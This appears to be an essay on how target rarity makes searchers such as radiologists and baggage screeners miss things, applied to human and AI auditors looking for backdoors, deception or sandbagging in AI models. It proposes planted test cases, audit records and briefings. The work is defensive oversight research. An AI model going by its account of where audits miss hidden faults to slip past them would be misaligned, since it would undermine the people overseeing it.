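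Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist who studies visual search, and his colleagues demonstrated the effect by having volunteers from the general public look for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. Half of the bags contained a weapon in one condition, and only 2% did in the other, but the weapons themselves were the same. Wolfe writes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that the volunteers missed about 20% of the weapons when they were common and about 40% when they were rare.

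The volunteers had no training, and they knew that a weapon they missed would not reach a real plane. Radiologists have years of practice and real patients, and either might protect them against the effect.

### Fifty cancers in a hospital's daily work

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested radiologists during their ordinary work at a Boston hospital. Birdwell chose 100 old mammograms, 50 that showed a cancer and 50 from women who had no sign of cancer for at least the next two years. Radiologists had originally read some of the 50 cancer cases as normal, one or two years before a later mammogram revealed the disease.

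The team gave the cases fictitious names and slipped them into the hospital's screening work over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case went to one of the service's 14 radiologists. The radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, but none reported recognising a planted case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory, in a single session of about three hours. They knew this was an experiment, and half of the cases they read had cancer.

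| | Clinic (about 1% cancers) | Laboratory (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Criterion, c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The first two rows are results from Evans and colleagues, and the last two are calculated from them using the formulas for d′ and c. The difference in misses is statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms is not. The pattern is the same among the six radiologists who took part in both phases.

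In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of those 15, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader. Finding those eight means little, because six readers who each missed 30% of cancers at random would all miss fewer than one cancer in 1,000. The seven that all six found are better evidence that the signs were plain enough for a competent reader to see.

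Wolfe told WBUR (2011), a Boston radio station, that nobody should take 30% as the hospital's real miss rate, because the set included many difficult cases. In the Scientific American article, Wolfe suggests rarity might cause roughly half of the misses in ordinary breast screening. That estimate assumes that rarity explains most of the gap between 30% and 12%, and that these hand-picked cancers are like the ones screening normally misses.

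The two phases differed in much more than prevalence, as Evans and colleagues admit, so the first assumption is open to doubt. One phase took place in a clinic and the other in a laboratory, where finding a cancer changed nothing for any patient. Evans and colleagues also had to treat the 14 clinic radiologists as one observer. A cleaner design was impractical because raising the prevalence in the clinic to even 10% would have revealed the experiment, and a laboratory version at 1% would have needed about 5,000 mammograms to include 50 cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that any rival explanation must involve something that made radiologists miss more cancers when they believed the patients were real, and that weaker motivation is unlikely to be the cause. Interruptions, tiredness and other work waiting seem more likely, and the design can't rule them out.

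In contrast to Evans and colleagues, the earlier paper *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) found that radiologists, on average, read the same mammograms significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory. If laboratory conditions make radiologists worse, Evans and colleagues may have underestimated the effect of rarity. But moving between a clinic and a laboratory can change performance in ways that nobody has fully explained, so the 18-point gap does not isolate the effect of rarity.

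### Stricter judgement or poorer discrimination?

The criterion was 0.44 stricter in the clinic than in the laboratory, favouring "clean" over "cancer". Discrimination also appears to have fallen by 0.42.

A stricter criterion alone would not account for the 30% miss rate in the clinic. With d′ held at its laboratory value of 1.79, a criterion just strict enough to cut false alarms from 27% to 20% would have raised misses from 12% to only about 17%. However, the clinic figures come from a single reading of each of the 100 cases. If we treat all the readings as independent, the fall in d′ is only about 1.4 times its standard error, while the shift in criterion is almost three times its own. So there is fairly good evidence that radiologists were stricter in the clinic, but only weak evidence that they were worse at telling cancer from normal tissue.

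Experiments that vary little besides prevalence support the same conclusion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with 1–30% targets and one with 40–60%. The criterion was 1.80 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while d′ differed by 0.13 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero. The criterion shifted more when the two prevalences were further apart and when participants were told after every answer whether it was right. The shift did not differ reliably between professionals and novices.

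Three things make the size of that average less certain. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when disappointing results stay unpublished, although Caruso and colleagues think differences between the tasks are a likelier explanation. They also had to exclude more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because the publications gave too little data. Finally, most of the low-prevalence conditions had a target prevalence of 2–5%, and very few went below 1%, as breast screening does.

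Few studies have tested specialists. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked experts and novices to tell cancerous blood cells from healthy ones. According to Caruso and colleagues' summary, experts as well as novices became stricter about calling a cell cancerous when cancerous cells were rare, provided they received feedback.

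The best-known negative result in radiology is still consistent with this picture. In 2003 David Gur and colleagues had radiologists read chest images in a laboratory at prevalences from about 2% to more than 20%, and found no change in the area under the ROC curve. That area is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen case with disease as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so it measures discrimination regardless of how strict the reader is. Evans and colleagues point out that when Gur's group later reanalysed the data, they found that the readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in the way expected from a shift of criterion. Such a shift can cause readers to miss more cancers even when the area under the curve stays constant.

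Kundel (2000), in *Disease prevalence and the index of detectability*, gathered 12 studies of lung cancer detection in real screening and diagnosis, with prevalence ranging from 0.9 to 476 cancers per 1,000 people. The calculated d′ was 3.9 at the lowest prevalence and 1.4 at the highest, which seems to contradict the earlier evidence by suggesting that radiologists see better when cancer is rare. Kundel suspects that this pattern comes from the formula for d′, which assumes two equally wide bell curves. If cancers vary more than clean cases do, a reader who becomes stricter gets a higher calculated d′ while staying on the same ROC curve. With the amount of extra variation that Kundel proposes, cutting false alarms from 20% to 1% would raise the calculated d′ by about 0.6.

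Part of a difference in d′ between a strict auditor and a lenient one could therefore come from the formula. This effect doesn't explain the Boston results, where the stricter readings had the lower d′.

### Telling people that targets are rare

Two experiments with radiologists kept the images the same and changed only what the readers believed about them. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues (2011) showed 22 experienced radiologists the same 30 chest X-rays twice. Fifteen of the images were abnormal. The researchers told one group that 9 were abnormal at one viewing and 15 at the other, and told a second group 15 and 22. They told a third group 15 at one viewing and gave no number at the other. Accuracy did not change measurably, but the radiologists made more fixations and spent longer on each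 image when they expected more abnormal images.

Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, used CT colonography, in which software turns a scan of the bowel into a video that moves along the bowel's inner surface. Thirteen trainee radiologists watched the same ten 30-second videos three times, each time believing that they came from a different population. Five of the videos contained a polyp, a growth that can become cancerous. The trainees identified the polyp in 71% of viewings when told that prevalence was 20%, in 86% when told it was 50%, and in 75% when told it was 80%.

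The drop from 86% to 71% was statistically significant, but Fanshawe and colleagues advise against giving it much weight. High expectations should not cause misses if low expectations do. Two of the five polyps accounted for most of the difference, and this was one of several secondary comparisons, any of which might have been significant by chance. Most measures of eye movement barely changed.

Neither experiment tested prevalence as low as in screening. The lowest prevalence that Reed and colleagues announced to readers was 30%. Fanshawe and colleagues went no lower than 20%, and they acknowledge that an effect might appear only below that. They also distinguish between being told that targets are rare and working through a long run of cases without one. Their readers had no time to learn the true prevalence from experience, and they cite a claim by other researchers that the actual mix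 of cases has more influence than information about it. Wolfe takes a similar view in the Scientific American article, arguing that people have little voluntary control over the effect and can't cancel it by reminding themselves that the search is important. If that is right, these experiments changed what readers were told, which matters less than the cases they see.

### Stricter decisions and shorter searches

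A searcher decides whether the item in view is a target and whether to keep looking. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, argue that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before calling an item a target and give up sooner when they have found nothing.

Wolfe and Van Wert had to rule out a simpler explanation, that people who answer "no" hundreds of times in a row get into the habit of answering "no" quickly. If so, people who nearly always answer "yes" should become quick to say "yes". Wolfe and Van Wert put weapons in 98% of the bags. False alarms rose, but "yes" answers did not speed up, and the rare "no" answers became much slower, as if people could not believe that a bag held no weapon and kept looking. In a second experiment, prevalence rose and fell in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. The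 criterion and the time taken to say "no" followed the wave, while d′ and the time taken to say "yes" stayed level.

Giving up early is often reasonable. Suppose a searcher has checked half of a display thoroughly and found nothing. If half of all displays contain a target, the unchecked half still has a one-in-three chance of containing one. If only 2% of displays contain a target, the chance is one in 100, and the next display may be a better use of the time.

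Stopping early leads to search errors, and a stricter criterion leads to recognition and decision errors. Eye tracking shows both effects. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019), as prevalence falls, people look at fewer objects in each display and are more likely to dismiss a target when they do look at it.

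The balance between the two probably depends on the task. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) attributes the effect in dynamic search to the first kind of decision alone. In some simple laboratory searches, part of the effect came from people pressing the key for "no" just before they saw the target, and they corrected themselves when the experimenters let them. Someone who writes a report on each case has more time to catch such a mistake.

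In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose mind wandering as a further cause. They analysed data from 60 online participants who had each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and in 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about the search or something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in displays that contained a target, minds wandered more often in the low-prevalence group. In most comparisons, adding prevalence to a statistical model that already included mind wandering did little to improve its fit. Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind wandering explains much of the prevalence effect, though probably not all.

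Boredom plausibly contributes to misses in any long search, but it does not explain the other effects of rarity. Rarity leads people to raise fewer false alarms and say "no" faster, whereas people whose minds wandered in this experiment raised more false alarms and took longer to say "no". The statistical results are also uncertain because each participant saw only one prevalence and the models included a separate baseline accuracy for each participant. Those baselines could have absorbed some of the difference between the groups. The experiment is better evidence that distraction adds misses than that it explains the effect of rarity in place of the two decisions described by Wolfe and Van Wert.

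### How strict should a searcher be?

Evans and colleagues call the response to rarity "probably adaptive" in most of life, and signal detection theory can make that precise. Let *p* be the prevalence. Let *M* be how much worse a miss is than a correct call on the same case, and *F* how much worse a false alarm is. Let *L* be a case's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the case contained a target than if it were clean.

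Before looking, the odds of a target are *p* to 1 − *p*. After looking, they are *L* times as high. Reporting a target is the better choice when those odds, weighted by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm:

*L* × *p* / (1 − *p*) × *M* > *F*

Rearranging this gives the smallest likelihood ratio that justifies a report:

*L* > [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [*F* / *M*]

With two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at the criterion c is *e* raised to the power d′ × c. The best criterion is therefore

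c = (1 / d′) × ln{[(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [*F* / *M*]}

A neutral criterion (c = 0) is best only when *M* / *F*, how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, equals (1 − *p*) / *p*. At 1% prevalence, a miss would have to be as bad as 99 false alarms for a neutral criterion to be best. If the two errors were equally bad, a searcher with the clinic's d′ of 1.37 would do best to report almost nothing, and would find about one target in 270.

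The next table supposes that the same searcher treats one miss as equal to 100 false alarms, whatever the prevalence.

| Prevalence | False alarms a miss must equal to justify a neutral criterion | Best hit rate if a miss equals 100 false alarms | False alarm rate that goes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 9 | 99% | 86% |
| 1% | 99 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.3% | 332 | 42% | 6% |
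| 0.1% | 999 | 16% | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

A searcher who followed this rule perfectly, with no lapse of attention or loss of skill, would miss 25% of targets at a prevalence of 1% and 84% at 0.1%. A rise in misses as targets become rare therefore does not prove that something has gone wrong. It becomes a problem when the searcher's criterion weighs misses against false alarms in a way that the people relying on the search would not accept.

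The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate how much worse a miss would have to be than a false alarm for an observed criterion to be the best one. For the Boston radiologists in the clinic, a miss would have to be as bad as about 80 false alarms at 1% prevalence, or about 270 at the 0.3% they were used to. In the laboratory, it would have to be as bad as fewer than two. If they had kept the laboratory's weighting of misses against false alarms and adjusted their criterion fully to 1% prevalence, they would have found only about 1% of the cancers.

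They found 70%, so they shifted far less than an ideal searcher would have if the harm from each kind of error stayed constant. Some of that shortfall may reflect people's usual reluctance to adjust far enough, and some surely arises because a missed cancer harms a patient only in the clinic. These ratios are rough, since Birdwell chose the cases partly for their difficulty, but any reasonable correction would still leave a large gap between the clinic and the laboratory.

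Loosening the criterion reduces misses but adds many false alarms. If a screening programme at 1% prevalence considered a miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the best policy at this level of discrimination would find 99% of cancers and call back 84% of healthy women. Searchers who face rare targets and high stakes therefore mainly need better discrimination (a higher d′). The same arithmetic applies to an auditor reading transcripts, whatever the auditor's psychology. For a behaviour that occurs in one transcript in a million, a neutral criterion makes sense only if missing it is as bad as a million false alarms.

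### The rarest kinds of target

The prevalences so far combine all kinds of targets, but some kinds are much rarer than others. About 0.5% of mammography cases contain a cancer, while fewer than 0.05% show architectural distortion, in which breast tissue is pulled out of its usual pattern.

Mitroff and Biggs (2013), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, studied very rare targets using data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for forbidden items. With millions of trials, they could measure detection even for items that almost never appeared. Detection fell with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. This relationship accounted for 92% of the variation in detection between items, and players did very badly on the rarest ones.

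The data come from people playing a phone game, and two possible causes of the higher miss rate can't be separated. Players had little reason to expect a rare item and little practice at recognising one. A radiologist who sees a certain sign once every few years has both disadvantages, and so would an auditor looking for a kind of backdoor that nobody on the team has met before. Even if problems of some sort were common in AI models, each particular kind could still be rare enough to be missed more often.

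## Does rarity mislead auditors in the same way?

In the luggage experiments, prevalence is a single number, because each bag gets one look and one answer. An audit has two prevalences, the share of models that have a hidden problem and the share of views that show it, and these can differ greatly.

### A common problem in rare views

Suppose an auditor has ten models to inspect, and five of them have a backdoor. A sparse autoencoder splits each model's activations into 100,000 features. In a backdoored model, ten of those features would reveal the trigger to anyone who carefully read the excerpts that activate them. Half of the models therefore have a backdoor, but even in those models only one feature in 10,000 reveals it.

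Suppose also that the auditor recognises 70% of the revealing features they read and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The table compares reading 1,000 features at random with reading a short list of 100 that includes five of the ten revealing features. Such a list might come from comparing the model with an earlier version.

| In a backdoored model | 1,000 features at random | Short list of 100 |
|---|---|---|
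| Share of opened views that reveal the trigger | 0.01% on average | 5% |
| Chance of opening at least one revealing view | 10% | 100% |
| Chance of recognising at least one | 7% | 70% to 99.8% |
| False leads | about 10 | about 1 |

The range in the third row depends on how alike the five revealing features are. If each gives the auditor an independent chance, the auditor will almost certainly recognise at least one. If they are so similar that an auditor who misses one misses them all, the auditor's chance is the same as with a single feature.

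An auditor who reads views at random usually never reaches one that shows the fault, even though half of the models are faulty. Clean models also produce false leads. An auditor who condemned a model over a single suspicious view would condemn practically every clean model after random reading, and about 63% of them after reading a short list. A suspicious view therefore justifies only further tests.

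CT has the same two levels, since nearly all the slices from a patient with a small lung nodule show no nodule. But in most experiments on prevalence, people give one answer per display, so the results can't show which level would affect an auditor more. If the cases people see influence them more than what they hear about prevalence, a long run of uninformative views should make an auditor need more evidence before flagging any one view, even in a batch where half of the models are faulty. The same auditor could still be too quick to call a whole model faulty. In the auditing game on sandbagging, two of the five models were faulty and the auditors accused four.

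### Uncovering a target without recognising it

A bag on a screen is visible all at once, but an auditor has to open each view. Psychologists call a search *interactive* when the searcher has to move things to see what is hidden. In *No stone unturned*, Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues (2026) tested whether rarity has its usual effects on this kind of search.

Participants looked for a letter T on the faces of on-screen cubes, which they turned by dragging with a mouse. All the other faces had an L. The first experiment used four cubes (24 faces) and the second used eight (48 faces). Each person searched 120 displays. A T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and in 50% for the other. After five practice trials, nobody told the participants whether their answers were right.

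People missed rare targets more often. In the first experiment, the odds of finding a rare T were roughly half the odds of finding a common one, although the estimate is imprecise and the true ratio could be anywhere from a quarter to nearly equal. In the second, the odds were about 40% as high. Rarity did not make people search less thoroughly or turn the cubes faster, although Dewis and colleagues had expected both, as happens with static displays. When there was no T, people uncovered about 95% of the material and took about the same time whether targets were rare or common.

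The searcher had uncovered the T, or it had been visible from the start, in about 92% of misses at low prevalence and about 96% at high prevalence, so rarity does not explain why people overlooked letters they had uncovered. Dewis and colleagues suspect that handling the cubes takes attention people need to recognise what is on them. They point to earlier experiments by Solman and colleagues, whose participants also moved targets without recognising them.

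If auditors behave similarly, a log of the views they opened records what they covered but is weak evidence that they recognized what was there. In about nine of every ten misses in the cube search, a log would have listed the face with the T, but it would not have shown whether the person looked at that face. Dewis and colleagues counted a face as uncovered once it had been visible for a quarter of a second, and they did not track eye movements, so in some of these misses the person may have been looking at another cube.

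The participants were students and online volunteers, not professional searchers. The search was also small. People uncovered a share of the faces that was about three percentage points higher with eight cubes than with four, so the experiments never reached the point at which people give up. Dewis and colleagues expect searchers to be less thorough in messier settings. Riggs, Cornes and colleagues (2017) say in *The importance of search strategy for finding targets in open terrain* that researchers understand very little about how exhaustively professionals such as police teams and soldiers search open ground.

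The cube results therefore apply best to an auditor with a short list. That auditor will probably open everything on it, and rarity will mislead them when they judge what they see. An auditor with 100,000 features has to choose which ones to open, and effort is likely to influence the choice. In *Easy does it* (2025), an earlier experiment by the same group, half of the cubes were "heavy" and needed two to three times as much dragging as the "light" ones. The T was equally likely to be on either kind, but people strongly preferred to start with the light cubes. For an auditor, a light cube might be a feature with a clear label and short, readable excerpts. A feature that responds to a strange string of characters, as a backdoor's might, would look like hard work.

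### When rarity leads to false alarms

Rarity can also make people report targets that are not there. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For about half of the students, the share of dots from the blue end fell in steps from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue.

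The same thing happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. It happened even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to keep their answers consistent, or offered $10 to each of the five most consistent.

Participants in these experiments never learned whether their answers were right. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) repeated the dot experiment with and without feedback after each answer, and cut the prevalence of blue dots from 50% to 10%. As blue dots became rarer, people who got feedback became less willing to call a dot blue, while those who got none became more willing. Their ability to tell the colors apart hardly changed in either condition.

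Lyu and colleagues explain this by what people can observe about their own performance. Take a searcher who detects 80% of targets and raises false alarms on 20% of the cases without one. In 100 cases with 50 targets, they say "yes" 50 times, miss ten targets and raise ten false alarms. In 100 cases with ten targets, they say "yes" 26 times, miss two targets and raise 18 false alarms. With feedback, the searcher learns that nearly all their errors are now false alarms and becomes stricter. Without feedback, the searcher notices only that they say "yes" about half as often, may suspect that they have grown too strict, and becomes more lenient.

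*False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (Schwark, Sandry and colleagues, 2012) suggests that people try to keep the numbers of misses and false alarms equal. To do so, the searcher in this example would have to miss about 47% of targets at 10% prevalence and 77% at 1%.

Rarity loosens people's criteria less reliably than it tightens them. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a T among Ls, with a T in 80% of displays in some blocks and 20% in others. With feedback, people missed a T more often when Ts were rare. Without feedback, the miss rate did not change reliably, but false alarms rose. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* found that neither experts nor novices shifted reliably without feedback. Its review of earlier work suggests that the loosening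 is most robust when a category has no clear outside standard, as with "blue" or "unethical".

People can also become stricter without feedback if they already know that targets are rare. In an experiment described in the blood-cell paper, researchers announced the prevalence before each block, and both experts and novices shifted their criterion accordingly. The radiologists Evans and colleagues tested in the clinic also knew how rare cancer is. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, trial-by-trial feedback added about 0.97 standard deviations to the shift in criterion. The average shift across all the studies was 1.80, so the shift in studies without feedback must still be sizeable, probably at least 0.8.

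### What auditors should expect

Nobody can tell auditors after every view whether they were right. *When experience does not promote expertise* makes the same point about people who check identity cards, who would not be needed if anyone already knew the truth. How rarity biases auditors probably depends on what they are looking for and how common they believe it is.

Deciding whether a decoded sentence is deceptive is more like judging a research proposal than finding a T. As developers train away blatant deception, auditors who inspect successive versions of a model may start to flag mild evasiveness that they would once have passed. Developers may also have good reasons to widen the definition of deception deliberately. Nobody could tell from a rising count of flags alone whether the model had become worse, the definition had changed or the auditors' standards had drifted.

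An auditor who tests a suspected backdoor trigger gets quick feedback on false alarms but none on misses. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, describes a similar imbalance in airport security. Screeners who open a suspicious bag learn at once whether they were right, but they probably get no feedback on a weapon they let through. By the reasoning of Lyu and colleagues, people who hear only about their false alarms should become stricter about what they flag, although the paper notes that the effects of partial and delayed feedback are unknown.

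So auditors may report too many vaguely defined problems, such as deception, and too few clearly defined ones, such as triggers. This prediction is based on experiments with dots, letters and cells, and nobody has tested it on auditors.

Rarity may not mislead AI auditors in the same way it misleads people. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor (2025) trained a tiny neural network to sort numbers into two categories. When one category became rare, the network missed 39% of its members and hardly ever put other numbers in it. The network had learned from correct answers, so it is more like a person who gets feedback than one who doesn't. It is also far simpler than the language models that act as AI auditors, which need to be tested separately.

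### Learning from confirmed cases

Radiologists sometimes learn from biopsies and later screenings whether they were right, but this feedback is late, incomplete and mostly about false alarms. At the Boston clinic's error rates and a prevalence of 0.3%, a radiologist who eventually learned whether each patient had cancer would hear of about 220 false alarms for each missed cancer. The Boston cases were harder than usual, but false alarms would far outnumber misses at any realistic rates.

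Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect on strictness when feedback came only as a summary after a block of trials, but they had just six comparisons, all from one publication, so the effect of late feedback remains unclear. Feedback after each case can have lasting effects. Wolfe had about 800 users of a phone app judge photographs of skin lesions in sets of 80. Melanomas made up 20% of the photographs in some sets and 50% in others. After a set with feedback, people were stricter on the next set if they had seen few melanomas and looser if they had seen many. The shift was as large in the second half of the next set as in the first, and waiting longer between sets made no significant difference. Sets without feedback had little effect on the next one.

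Most of the confirmed cases that auditors can practise on are models with planted problems, and in a collection like *AuditBench*, every model has one. Auditors who train on such models and are told the answers would probably start work on real models with a looser criterion for reporting a problem than auditors who trained on a realistic mix. That could offset some of the strictness that rarity causes, but also lead to more false alarms.

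Short-term feedback does not seem to improve discrimination, but long experience probably does. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* reports two experiments with 518 people, about half of whom received feedback after every trial. The feedback reduced their bias but did not make them better at the task. In the blood-cell experiments, medical professionals were right about 80% of the time, against 68% for novices who had just completed a training session with feedback. Years of work with confirmed cases probably account for part of that gap. Auditors have no comparable stock of hidden problems that arose naturally, so they have had little chance to learn what such problems look like.

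Auditors could at least copy the radiologists' habit of going back to earlier images once a cancer has appeared. Anthropic gained confirmed cases to review when monitored use revealed behaviours that the 24-hour check of Mythos Preview had missed. A team with such cases could reopen the views from its original audit and see whether any had shown signs of the behaviour. It would need the list of views and the same snapshot of the model.

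### Briefing auditors and recording their work

Telling auditors only that "hidden problems are rare" could make them stricter, as announcements of prevalence did to participants in the blood-cell experiment. The risk is uncertain, since radiologists in other experiments hardly reacted to what researchers told them about prevalence. But a briefing can easily be more precise and tell auditors that the model may well have a problem, if there is reason to think so, and that most views will not show it even if it does.

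Reminding auditors of the stakes might help a little, although Wolfe doubts it. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, found that untrained volunteers missed fewer cancers in mammograms when the instructions stressed the medical importance of the task. Signing a pledge to do their best made no difference with mammograms. In another experiment, the researchers told people that they were missing about 40% of cancers, when most missed 20%. Misses fell, but false alarms rose, and people's ability to tell cancers from normal images stayed the same. Professional auditors presumably know the stakes already, and false feedback would stop working once they found out it was false.

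People's idea of "blue" widened despite warnings and money, so a written definition of deception may not keep auditors' standards from drifting either. A team can check for drift as Levari and colleagues did, by showing auditors some of the same material again. If auditors flag views that they passed six months earlier, their standard has changed.

The record of an audit should state how many views were available, how many the auditor opened and how the auditor chose them. If the record says "We read 1,000 of 100,000 features, chosen at random", a reader can work out that the auditor would usually miss a problem visible in only ten of the 100,000. The auditor could also write one line on what each opened feature seems to respond to. If a trigger comes to light later, that line will help show whether the auditor noticed it. At half a minute each, notes on 1,000 features would take more than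 eight hours, while notes on a short list of 100 would take less than one.

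## Can planted test cases measure and reduce misses?

The record of an audit can list every view the auditor opened, but not the problems the auditor missed. To count misses, someone has to know the answers in advance. Airports do this with *planted cases*, which have known answers and are mixed in with the real cases a searcher checks.

### False weapons in real luggage

A baggage screener may work for years without seeing a real bomb. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, in which software adds a pre-recorded X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports the threat learns at once that it was fictional. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) write in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that the system makes targets less rare and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get.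 It also measures each screener's hit rate. At many airports that follow EU rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum has to retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners found 88% of the projected threats. The researchers also had 51 screeners rate the realism of 600 images, and the screeners judged about a third unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others lay where no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those in bags.

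Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find. The overstatement could be large, since *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, from undercover tests in the United States. Those tests also covered searches of passengers' bodies, however, so that figure is not directly comparable with the hit rate. The hit rate is more useful for comparing screeners, because those who find more projected threats also do better on a separate certification test.

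Projection may improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) cite research that found higher detection rates at airports with the system than at those without it. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But the two groups of airports may have differed in other ways, and outsiders can't check much because the system's performance data are secret.

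### Bursts of frequent targets

Laboratory experiments show more clearly how planted targets affect a searcher. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect, including slower responses and a second searcher. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only a *high-prevalence burst* raised the detection of rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. A burst is a short run of cases in which targets are common and the searcher gets feedback on every answer.

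*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which volunteers searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage without feedback. Only 2% of the images contained a target. Ten bursts of 40 images, half of them with targets, interrupted the search. The volunteers then missed rare targets at no higher a rate than common ones. Their d′ stayed about the same, so they had become more willing to report a target without getting better at recognising one. The bursts also increased the number of images they had to search by 40%.

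Wolfe and colleagues later tested newly trained airport screeners. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners searched five sets of bags, of which only the fourth contained many threats. They found a larger share of the threats in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where threats were rare again. Chen and Howe report that bursts of frequent targets raised d′ in this experiment and in one with specialists who screen cells for cervical cancer. They suggest that bursts improve discrimination only in tasks where rarity had made it worse.

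It is not clear how long the effect lasts. Citing earlier work, Chen and Howe say it wears off over a few dozen cases, but in Wolfe's skin-lesion study the shift did not appear to fade during the next set of images. We can't tell from the 2007 experiment, because a new burst came about every 100 images. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who get feedback only during bursts use them to estimate how common targets are in general. Nobody has shown that the effect of one burst lasts a full working day, or that a burst in one task helps with a different one.

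Planted targets can also work when they are scattered through a session instead of shown in bursts. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. They added 50 displays with feedback, either as a burst in the middle or scattered throughout. In the scattered version, every added display contained a T. Both versions raised the hit rate on the original displays by similar amounts, and false alarms stayed at about 2% or less.

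Becker and colleagues then had people search for either a T or an O, and varied how often each letter appeared in the planted displays. Detection improved more for letters that appeared there more often, and did not improve for a letter that never appeared there.

With planted displays, 32 participants found 75.6% of the targets, up from 68.0%. Eye tracking showed that they looked at more of the targets, though they looked at no more items overall and were no better at recognising a target once they had looked at it. When most of the planted targets were Os, people looked first at the items that resembled an O. Auditors who practise on backdoors triggered by strange strings of characters might therefore get better at finding similar backdoors but no better at detecting a model that flatters its users.

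Chen and Howe asked whether planted cases are a better use of staff time than a second reader. In their simulated breast screening, the target was a blurred disc in visual noise and appeared in 4% of the images. In one condition, two people read each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image and the time saved went to planted targets, which raised prevalence to 44%. The readers, who knew about the planted targets, found more of the real ones, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and d′ did not improve. With easier targets, the evidence of a gain in d′ was weak. The experiments had seven pairs of first readers, all without medical training, but Chen and Howe saw no case for a clinical trial.

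### Why radiologists rarely read fictional patients

The Boston study by Evans and colleagues showed that a hospital can plant old cases in its daily work, at least for research, but hospitals have not made this routine. In 2016, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* noted that Wolfe's group had not yet had a chance to try bursts in radiology.

Phelps, Callen and colleagues (2018) surveyed radiologists about this idea in *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?*, published in *Academic Radiology*. They emailed all 1,503 members of an association of university radiologists, and 153 replied. Of these, 44% disagreed that fictional patients should be used to monitor performance, 31% agreed and the rest were neutral. Only 10% responded, so the survey may not represent the profession.

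The most common worry was time away from clinical work (89%), followed by the confusion that would result when a radiologist tried to phone in an abnormal result for a patient who does not exist (84%). An airport screener's mistake about a fictional gun is over in seconds, but other people act on a radiologist's report. Many also feared lawsuits (72%) or disciplinary action (67%). Only 27% wanted some fictional patients to have rare diseases, although searchers are especially likely to miss rare targets.

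Radiologists can instead take a separate test. AuntMinnieEurope's *Self-tested QA could become routine for Dutch breast imagers* describes one in which they read screening mammograms and compare their answers with those of an expert panel. This avoids putting fictional patients into hospital records. But the radiologists know they are taking a test, so their scores may not match their performance in the clinic.

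### How much a score can prove

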